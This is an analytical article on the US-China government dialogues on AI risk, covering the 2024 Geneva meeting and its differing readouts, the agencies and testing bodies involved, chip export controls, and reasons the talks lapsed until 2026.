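# China's AI dialogues with other governments, and why the US-China talks stopped between 2024 and 2026

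## What is an AI dialogue between governments?

An AI dialogue between governments is a meeting, or a series of meetings, at which officials of two or more states discuss the dangers they see in AI, the rules they apply to it at home and, sometimes, what they might do together. China has held such talks since 2023 with the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments. The US-China talks matter most because American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Officials of the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. No second meeting followed before the two governments set up a new dialogue in September 2026.

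### Dialogue, negotiation and treaty

In a dialogue between governments, officials explain their own approach and question the other side's without taking on new obligations. In a negotiation, each party makes concessions in return for the other's. A negotiation may lead to a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the US-China talks to stay that modest. They envision technical specialists meeting regularly to share research, plans and methods. They call this "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each government tests models or restrains developers because it thinks the step is worthwhile, without waiting for the other to reciprocate.

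Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that they should aim at safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that the governments would first have to rebuild the minimum of trust that red lines require. Their own position has an obvious weakness, since restraint that each government would have exercised anyway can't be credited to the talks. They are betting that information changes what a government thinks is worth doing, so that officials who hear how a model failed a test abroad will run the test at home.

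A shared list of risks is the least demanding result a dialogue can produce. MacCarthy and Schonander propose three: AI that helps people attack computer systems, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliability, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Even this list determines what officials prepare for and which experts they bring.

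An exchange of testing methods goes further. Before a company releases a model, testers check it for dangerous abilities, partly by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. Governments can compare these methods without sharing any model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that Washington expected to exchange such practices with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is uncertain how much detail the Americans will give. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also reveals what the testers know about building one, and President Donald Trump told reporters in September, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

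A dialogue can also produce a notification procedure, under which one government tells the other about a serious incident involving an AI system. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that each government must first require its own companies to report incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. Agreeing on that threshold is effectively a negotiation, so dialogue and negotiation differ in degree.

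The last product is a shared statement by leaders. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's; their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a statement creates no legal duty and provides no way to check compliance, but it puts a leader on record, which makes a later reversal more awkward.

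### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In an official dialogue, or track one, serving officials speak for their governments, as they did in Geneva. Track two brings together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In track 1.5, serving officials join the experts but attend in a private capacity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing began holding track 1.5 meetings on cybersecurity in 2009.

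In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, defends track two against sceptics who ask what people without power can settle. He says that participants can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. He suggests that such talks may supply better ideas than official ones, but does not claim that they have better access. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the same dialogue, describes its progress as jagged, with whole meetings at which nothing seems to move. Both men are describing their own work, so their account of its value calls for some caution.

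Any of these formats can lead to a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. In September 2026, for example, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication. Such a memorandum gives commanders a way to ask what the other side is doing before they assume it is hostile, and it need not limit any weapons.

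### How to read two readouts of one meeting

Each government issues a readout, its own summary of the talks. The two readouts are often the only public record, because governments seldom publish a transcript. The day after the Geneva meeting, for example, the White House published its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full.

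The details that appear in both texts are the safest to rely on. Both governments gave the same date and place and largely the same agencies, and both reported that the two sides explained how they handle AI risk. Each government also reported making a complaint that the other left out. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wrote that they had objected to US restrictions on their AI sector. A complaint's absence from one text is not evidence that it wasn't made.

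The grammatical subject of each sentence also matters. "The United States affirmed the need to maintain open lines of communication" is one government's position. In the Chinese text, "Both parties recognized" that AI brings opportunities and risks is a claim of agreement, which is firm only when the other government makes it too. For example, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the September 2026 summit set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents between the two countries. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both the dialogue and the channel but calls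 the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue and the channel can therefore be treated as agreed, and the change of vocabulary as an American claim.

Adjectives are less informative, though "candid", the White House's word for the Geneva meeting, is the usual diplomatic term for open disagreement. Single words in translation are the least informative, because translators choose different words. Geopolitechs has China protesting against American "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's English site, has "restrictions and repression".

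### Who speaks for each side

No ministry in either capital owns the subject of AI. The bodies below have the strongest claims to a seat.

| Body | Its ordinary work | Its part in US-China AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Foreign Ministry, Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Relations with the US and other countries of the region | Led in 2024 |
| Foreign Ministry, Department of Arms Control | Disarmament, including UN talks on autonomous weapons | A natural lead for military AI; absent from the published list for 2024 |
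| Ministry of Commerce | Trade talks and China's own export controls | A voice on trade and chips |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Attended in 2024 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Attended in 2024 |
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules for online content and public AI services | Attended in 2024 |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Attended in 2024 |
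| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The Communist Party's coordination of foreign policy | Attended in 2024 |
| **United States** | | |
| National Security Council | White House coordination of security policy | Led in 2024, with State |
| State Department | Diplomacy | Led in 2024, with the National Security Council |
| Treasury | Finance and sanctions | Its secretary is the main public voice in 2026 |
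| Commerce Department | Export controls; also houses the US testing centre | Attended in 2024 |

A government's choice of lead agency is a clue to what it wants from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets Beijing's choice of a regional department to lead the talks in 2024 as a sign that it saw AI, like climate before it, as another way to steady the whole relationship. Washington sent technology and national security officials and wanted a specialised channel on risk.

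By 2026 AI had become part of the trade talks. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed it with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, days before the September summit. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also places the exchange within economic and trade consultations. This arrangement means that people close to both presidents discuss AI. Because the same negotiators handle tariffs, it also exposes AI to linkage, the practice of making talks on one matter depend on how the other side behaves on another.

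When delegations do not match, officials face questions they have no authority to answer. A diplomat responsible for North America cannot promise a regulator's test results, and a White House technology adviser cannot relax trade rules alone. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Chinese technical ministries also attended, so the mismatch was mainly in who led the delegations. Hass instead blames diplomats for not aligning the two agendas beforehand, and calls the result "shambolic". Governments could address both problems by settling the agenda first and then sending senior officials and specialists together.

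US export controls on chips come up whichever agencies attend the talks. The Commerce Department has applied these controls to China in their present broad form since October 2022. They forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips and require a licence for some less advanced ones. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the department had just tightened the rules on renting computing power in data centres abroad.

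### Who tests the models

An exchange of testing methods needs testers on both sides. The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and it tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. The experts who would compare methods with Chinese testers therefore work for the same department that restricts chip exports to China.

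China has no single state institute of this kind. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research bodies that introduced itself to foreign audiences in Paris in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association represents its members abroad, and the members do the testing. The Cyberspace Administration also requires a security assessment of many public AI services before launch, and much of that assessment concerns political content. An American team looking for a partner to study biological weapons risks, for example, would have to work out which of these bodies does comparable work.

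Governments with testing institutes already have a forum for such comparisons, but China is not a member. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, members presented the findings of their first joint testing exercise there. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the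 United States.

The British list gives no reason for China's absence. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, despite its importance to frontier AI and its apparent willingness to take part in international governance. This is an outside interpretation, not a reason stated by a member. It looks stronger than the more practical explanation that China had no institute to send in November 2024, three months before its association was formed. The network also admitted similar government offices, and China has remained outside since the association was formed.

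### Timeline

- **1-2 November 2023:** China joins the United States, the United Kingdom and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in England.
- **15 November 2023:** Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first government meeting on AI, in Geneva.
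- **16 November 2024:** Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** The China AI Safety and Development Association makes its first appearance, in Paris.
- **7 April 2026:** The US company Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model able to find unknown software flaws, and withholds it from the public.
- **19 May 2026:** China's Foreign Ministry confirms that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI.
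- **23-25 September 2026:** Xi visits Washington; the two governments establish the dialogue and agree to create an incident channel.
- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent then reports an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI.

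## What happened at the US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024?

The Geneva meeting followed from an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, who met at the Filoli Estate, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and decided that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety, while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the decision without giving a purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

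Even a modest agreement had taken months of preparation, according to China-US Focus (2024). Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented US export controls and distrusted a safety initiative from a competitor. Gewirtz says they eventually agreed to take part because other countries were looking to the two powers for leadership and because they saw little downside. They may therefore have accepted the meeting without wanting any particular result from it.

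Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed some cooperation was necessary, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again before the Geneva meeting, according to AllSides' *US and China to hold first talks to reduce risk of AI* (2024).

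### Two published agendas

American officials briefed reporters by telephone on Friday 10 May, four days before the meeting. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes them as saying that the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim for particular deliverables. They ruled out technical collaboration, joint research and bargaining over "technology protection policies", which include export controls. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) reports that one official wanted to hear how each government defines "risk" and "safety", and expected no joint statement.

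According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China's Foreign Ministry announced a broader agenda that it said both sides had agreed to: the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item gave the Chinese delegation room to raise export controls, the one subject the Americans had just refused to negotiate, so the quarrel was predictable from the two announcements.

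Events that spring made it more likely. In April, Biden had signed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, as Dou (2024) noted in the Washington Post. In early May, Reuters reported that the administration was also considering limits on China's access to the most advanced AI models themselves. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a Global Times article on the talks, mentioned that report.

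### The day and the two readouts

The delegations met on 14 May at a Geneva hotel and talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired for China. The US co-chairs were Seth Center, who was serving as the State Department's envoy on new technologies, and Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council. China's nine or so officials came from six bodies, so most of those bodies can have sent only one or two people.

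The meeting produced no joint statement or agreed project. The table compares the White House readout with Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | A meeting to discuss "AI risk and safety" | The first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
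| Risk | The two sides compared their approaches to safety and risk management; AI systems must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | The two sides explained their views of the risks and their measures against them; both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| Development | AI's benefits matter for developing and developed countries alike | Both sides described how they use AI for economic and social development |
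| "Misuse" | The US raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" | No mention |
| "Restrictions and pressure" | No mention | China took a "stern stance" on US restrictions and pressure in AI |
| United Nations | No mention; the US wants to keep building "global consensus" | The UN should lead; China wants a widely accepted global framework and standards |
| Further meetings | The US affirmed the need for open lines of communication; no date | Both sides recommitted themselves to what their leaders had agreed in San Francisco; no date |

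*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, notes that the White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. A Geopolitechs commentary on the readouts guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the Americans had an election audience in mind. The briefing on 10 May is better evidence, because it came from the government that made the complaint. *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, says that an official at the briefing described China as rapidly deploying AI across its civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The complaint therefore probably covered military uses as well as surveillance.

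The Chinese complaint was probably about the chip controls, which Beijing had already attacked, and an order Biden signed in August 2023 that restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Neither measure appears in the ministry's text, so it is unclear how specific Yang's delegation was.

The two governments disagreed about the United Nations' role in writing the rules for AI. Every state has a voice at the UN, and Keaten and Chan observe that giving it the lead could sideline the United States. But the legal scholar Karman Lucero, in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, recalls that Washington led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the American readout repeats those words almost exactly. The Americans were therefore willing to use the UN to state principles, but, as Geopolitechs noticed,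 they seemed reluctant to speak of "rules" or "standards", which China wanted the UN to produce.

Neither readout gave a date, place or topic for a second meeting, although the last row of the table suggests that more talks would follow. The Chinese name for the event implied a series, and Geopolitechs judged a second meeting likely, but none had taken place when Biden left office.

### What the Americans have said since

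The fullest account from people in the room came two years later, when four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. They said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. "Runaway AI" is the newspaper's term for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

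The article does not identify the four, but they describe the American delegation's hopes from the inside, so some or all of them were probably American. They remember high hopes, whereas officials promised nothing at the 10 May briefing. Both accounts may be true, since officials often lower expectations in public while hoping for more. The Chinese readout supports their account on the main point, confirming that the Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions. Lucero, writing three months after the meeting, also found that China had resisted American efforts to separate AI risk from export controls.

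Sullivan oversaw the policy but was not in the delegation. He said Chinese officials regarded much of the American talk about misaligned or uncontrollable systems as "a bit abstract" and remote from the way AI was spreading in China. He also said they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious. He doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), or as unaware of its dangers, as it claims. As evidence he cites Chinese laboratory leaders, who follow American work closely and complained in 2026 that they lacked computing power. But this is much better evidence about the laboratories in 2026 than about what a group of ministry officials believed in May 2024.

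Matt Sheehan's account suggests that the officials' indifference was real. He told ChinaTalk that the 2024 version of an official Chinese roadmap on AI risks contained very little about safety in the American sense. The 2025 version gave more space to misuse and loss of control, but people involved in the policy told him that even then the subject was on the agenda and they did not yet know what they thought of it. If they were still undecided in September 2025, the delegation in Geneva had no settled view sixteen months earlier and may have been sincere in calling the danger theoretical.

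### Was the US agenda about military AI?

Accounts of the meeting disagree on what the Americans came to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it "focused on AI military applications". Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the US side brought technical experts to discuss in detail the most extreme risks from AI.

Some reports from 2024 support the military version. Nextgov's summary of the briefing mentioned the roles AI can play in military and national security matters. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

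Stronger evidence suggests that the meeting was about the risks of advanced AI in general rather than weapons. When a reporter asked whether nuclear weapons would be the priority, the American official answered that the talks would cover "the full range of risks". The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), released the day before the meeting, gave the subject as "the risks of advanced AI systems" and did not mention military use. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, which would be strange for a meeting about weapons. The four attendees also remember an argument about runaway AI.

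Military AI was therefore probably one item in a general discussion of advanced systems. The two subjects also overlap: Lucero lists autonomous weapons, AI-aided biological warfare and the spread of advanced hardware and software to non-state groups among the risks that Washington raises in such talks, and most of these could belong to either subject. Officials would also naturally mention nuclear war to reporters just after the meeting, because the two sides agreed about it, and disappointed participants would naturally remember the argument about loss of control.

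### The Chinese account

According to China's Foreign Ministry, the Chinese delegation followed the agenda published the day before. It set out its view of the risks, argued for a leading role for the UN and raised its own concerns. In its readout, the ministry treated American restrictions as part of the subject. A government that believes another is trying to stop it from building advanced AI has some reason to ask about that before discussing how to make advanced AI safe.

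Scholars quoted in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, made the argument more bluntly. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University said that China had acted responsibly in pointing out inappropriate American conduct, and accused Washington of weaponising AI to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the officials' remarks before the meeting as a sign that American hardliners would not change, and thought China had come anyway out of concern for global interests. More positively, *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), in the state-run China Daily, reported that experts saw a new platform for each country to learn from the other's experience of governing AI.

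A commentary in Geopolitechs, written by a participant in several expert discussions with Americans in the preceding months, gives the most detailed explanation of the Chinese attitude. The writer found that most Chinese experts cared first about their country's right to develop AI and about where American controls would stop. Some also thought that China was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies were legally required to watermark AI output, check that their training data was lawful and carry out safety evaluations. The United States had no comparable statute and relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not survive the coming election. Chinese officials and companies therefore had little confidence that Washington would or could regulate its own industry.

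This is a fair criticism of the American position in 2024, but it does not fully answer the American question. China had more AI law than the United States, but little of it covered the risks the Americans had come to discuss. Lucero points out that China's binding national rules on AI dealt mainly with content, requiring models to conform to the party's positions, and Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories test far less than American ones for the most dangerous capabilities.

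The two sides also used the same words for different things. Geopolitechs explains "existential risks" as the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For the Americans, the phrase would also have covered a system that escapes human control. Chinese scholars had proposed another starting point in *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What can the China-US AI dialogue talk about?"), an essay that the Center for Strategic and International Studies translated. It argued that defence offered less scope for useful discussion than the social problems AI creates and the use of AI against crime and terrorism. The American plan to begin with definitions was therefore sensible, but seven hours was a short time to settle them while also arguing about chips.

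### Failure or first step?

Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and thinks better preparation would have helped. The published agendas only partly support him. They differed, but both governments could see this beforehand, and more meetings between diplomats would not have resolved the difference unless one side had given way. According to Singer, the Chinese side wanted relief from export controls, while the American side wanted to discuss extreme risks. He adds that "chips for safety", a bargain in which the United States would ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, was rejected in 2024. He does not say whether anyone proposed it in Geneva.

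Preparation might still have allowed the two sides to limit the dispute over chips to one session and spend the rest of the day on AI risk. Neither readout shows how much of the seven hours the dispute took.

Within days of the meeting, Geopolitechs called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but approvingly, because relations were so tense that a calm discussion was already a success. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, similarly concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says that it mattered as the first of its kind and that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. His concession is credible because it counts against his own policy. His claim about areas of risk is harder to check, since he does not name them and neither readout lists any. The most likely candidate is the danger of a computer starting a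 nuclear war. Officials on both sides reportedly stressed this danger in Geneva, and Biden and Xi made a joint statement about it six months later.

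## Why was there no second meeting under Biden?

In August 2024, three months after Geneva, the two governments agreed to hold another round of AI talks. Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without holding it, and neither government has published an explanation. Former officials and outside analysts have pointed to the make-up of the delegations, the dispute over chips, Chinese distrust, Taiwan and the American election. Each probably mattered somewhat. They can be compared by looking at what else Washington and Beijing managed to do in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure.

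### What the two governments promised

Jake Sullivan visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August. CGTN's *Xi-Biden interaction, red lines and agreements* (2024) describes it as the first visit by a US national security adviser in eight years and reports that Sullivan and Wang Yi talked for more than eleven hours. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides agreed on a video call between regional military commanders and on a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". Yang Tao, who had chaired the Geneva talks for China, repeated this to reporters the next day.

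The American account was less definite. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says the two men discussed "next steps" on AI safety and risk, but doesn't mention a second round. Sullivan came closer to the Chinese account in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), where he spoke of "work towards another round". Both governments therefore at least said they wanted another meeting, but only the Chinese said it had been agreed, and neither gave a date.

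At the same press conference, a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve with China by January. He named the trade in synthetic drugs and communication between the two militaries, then flashpoints he would have to manage, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. He did not mention AI. He was answering off the cuff and may have forgotten it, so the omission would mean little if later statements did not match it.

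In late September, *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (Peng, 2024) still described the second round as something the two sides had agreed to hold. Neither government mentioned it in its readout of the Biden-Xi meeting in Lima on 16 November, both of which Pekingnology reprints in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. Both readouts praise a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI, but neither includes AI in its list of channels that the presidents valued or wanted to keep using, such as military, economic and financial ones.

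### Mismatched delegations

If the Geneva delegations were as badly matched as MacCarthy, Schonander and Singer believe, each side had reason to expect little from a second meeting.

Seth Center, who co-led the American delegation, gives a different explanation. In an interview in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said that the Chinese officials were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". By his account, Beijing chose its approach, and sending different people would not have changed it. Center is not neutral about why the talks failed, since he co-led them, but his account fits the presence of Chinese technical ministries in Geneva.

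Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. By August both governments knew who had attended the May meeting, and they still agreed to meet again. If the delegations were the problem, they could have changed them. There is no public sign that they tried, and the head of the same regional department that had led the first round announced the second. The mismatch helps to explain why Geneva produced so little, and it may have left people on both sides unenthusiastic, but it is not enough to explain why a meeting they had agreed to hold never took place.

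### Export controls and "chips for safety"

Sullivan was responsible for both the AI talks and much of the policy the Chinese objected to. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he recalls starting in 2021 from the premises that China was determined to overtake the United States as the world's leading power, including in technology, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the competition turned out. The first premise led to controls on chips, and the second to talks about AI risk. The interviewer describes the resulting doctrine as an attempt to stay several generations ahead of China, especially in semiconductors and AI. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the talks were also meant to keep China behind.

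Sullivan called his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. In August Wang Yi urged him to stop suppressing China's economy and technology, and Yang told reporters that the yard had kept expanding until it had no limits. Xi raised the subject again in Lima. Sullivan answered there that the administration would keep the policy to the end of its term and urge its successor to do the same (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

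A "chips for safety" bargain might have broken the deadlock. It would have suited Beijing, which badly wanted chips and could have got them by promising, for example, to test its models for dangers it then thought remote.

Such a trade suited Washington much less. Once China had the chips, it could quietly stop keeping a promise about testing, and the US couldn't take the chips back. The promise would also be difficult to check. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is harder to count algorithms or work out everything that one of them can do. Before they left for Geneva, American officials had ruled out bargaining over technology controls. Singer thinks Washington was right to reject the idea in 2024 and should reject it again. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose any such trade, but Beijing would welcome their condition that Washington not use safety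 talks, as it uses export controls, to limit what Chinese models can do.

No Chinese text of the bargain is public, so it is unclear exactly what Washington rejected. It may have been a formal offer, a hint from a diplomat, or only an idea that the Americans expected and decided to refuse in advance.

A week after Geneva, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, predicted that the controls would overshadow any later meeting. It also argued that governments cannot fully separate an AI dialogue from the rest of their relationship. Both points look sound. But the controls were already in force when Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023, when his officials travelled to Geneva and when Wang agreed to a second round. The controls alone can't explain why the governments met in May but not in October.

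I expect the controls worked more indirectly. The Chinese delegation would have come to the second round to protest again, and the Americans would have known they had nothing to offer in reply. Busy officials can let a meeting like that lapse without cancelling it, simply by never setting a date.

### China's case

Chinese officials would not accept that the chip controls were just one obstacle among several. In August, Yang listed four red lines in relations with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. He warned that crossing them would "render the guardrails useless". American officials often use "guardrails" for arrangements such as the AI dialogue, and Beijing considers chip controls a violation of its right to development. So the Chinese argument is that Washington was asking for guardrails while crossing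 a red line that made them useless.

Xi made a related complaint in Lima. According to the Chinese readout, he said that if the United States always says one thing and does another, it damages its own image and the trust between the two countries.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) is the fullest version of this argument by a scholar. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that the main obstacles are political, since experts from the two countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue and stop describing every development in AI as a move in a contest. Xiao was writing about the 2026 talks, but the advice applies equally well to 2024, when news of possible controls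 on AI models broke days before the Geneva meeting.

Xiao also criticises Beijing for not stating publicly what it wanted from the new dialogue, which left the Americans to propose much of the agenda. That was partly true in 2024 as well. The Chinese delegation had a clear grievance and clearly preferred the UN, but it is hard to find a specific proposal about AI risk that it wanted the Americans to accept.

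China has a fair point that the United States was inconsistent in asking a rival to discuss restraint while openly trying to slow that rival down. But this inconsistency does not fully explain why there was no second meeting. The Chinese accounts of the August and November talks include many complaints about technology restrictions, but no demand that any be lifted before a second AI round. Beijing had shown that summer that it was willing to announce a condition when it wanted one.

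### Suspicion and urgency

Chinese distrust went beyond chips. Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap applies to risk reduction in general. For example, the nuclear statement Biden and Xi made in Lima was a single sentence that almost nobody disagrees with, but Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate.

He gives two reasons: the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals of this kind, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) reports that the United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and that American officials hoped China would match it as an early result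 of the Geneva talks. China had also declined to sign an American-proposed declaration on the military use of AI in November 2023. Its delegation did not give a detailed reason, but Camp and Bachman suggest that Beijing may have been reluctant to limit its military options.

Washington also distrusted Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a worry in Washington that Beijing presents itself as the weaker party to win concessions. The usual examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under President Obama, since many in Washington now believe that those agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. American officials who remembered those agreements had little reason to rush into a second round of AI talks either.

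Low urgency is probably the more important half of this explanation. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang expected the process to last for years, and someone who expects that does not worry much if a meeting slips from autumn to spring. The phrase "at an appropriate time" fits this lack of urgency rather well.

The Chinese government announced the second round most clearly, which counts against the idea that it thought the talks were a trap. But it may have valued having a dialogue more than what was discussed. A dialogue showed that relations were stable and that China was a responsible power, and it gave Chinese diplomats a place to object to the controls. The government could want those benefits and still be in no hurry to discuss loss of control.

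### Taiwan and the suspended arms-control talks

On 17 July 2024, China publicly stopped a different set of talks, on arms control and non-proliferation. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington the previous November, and the Americans wanted another round. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that continued American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", so China would hold off discussing a new round (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said the responsibility lay entirely with the United States.

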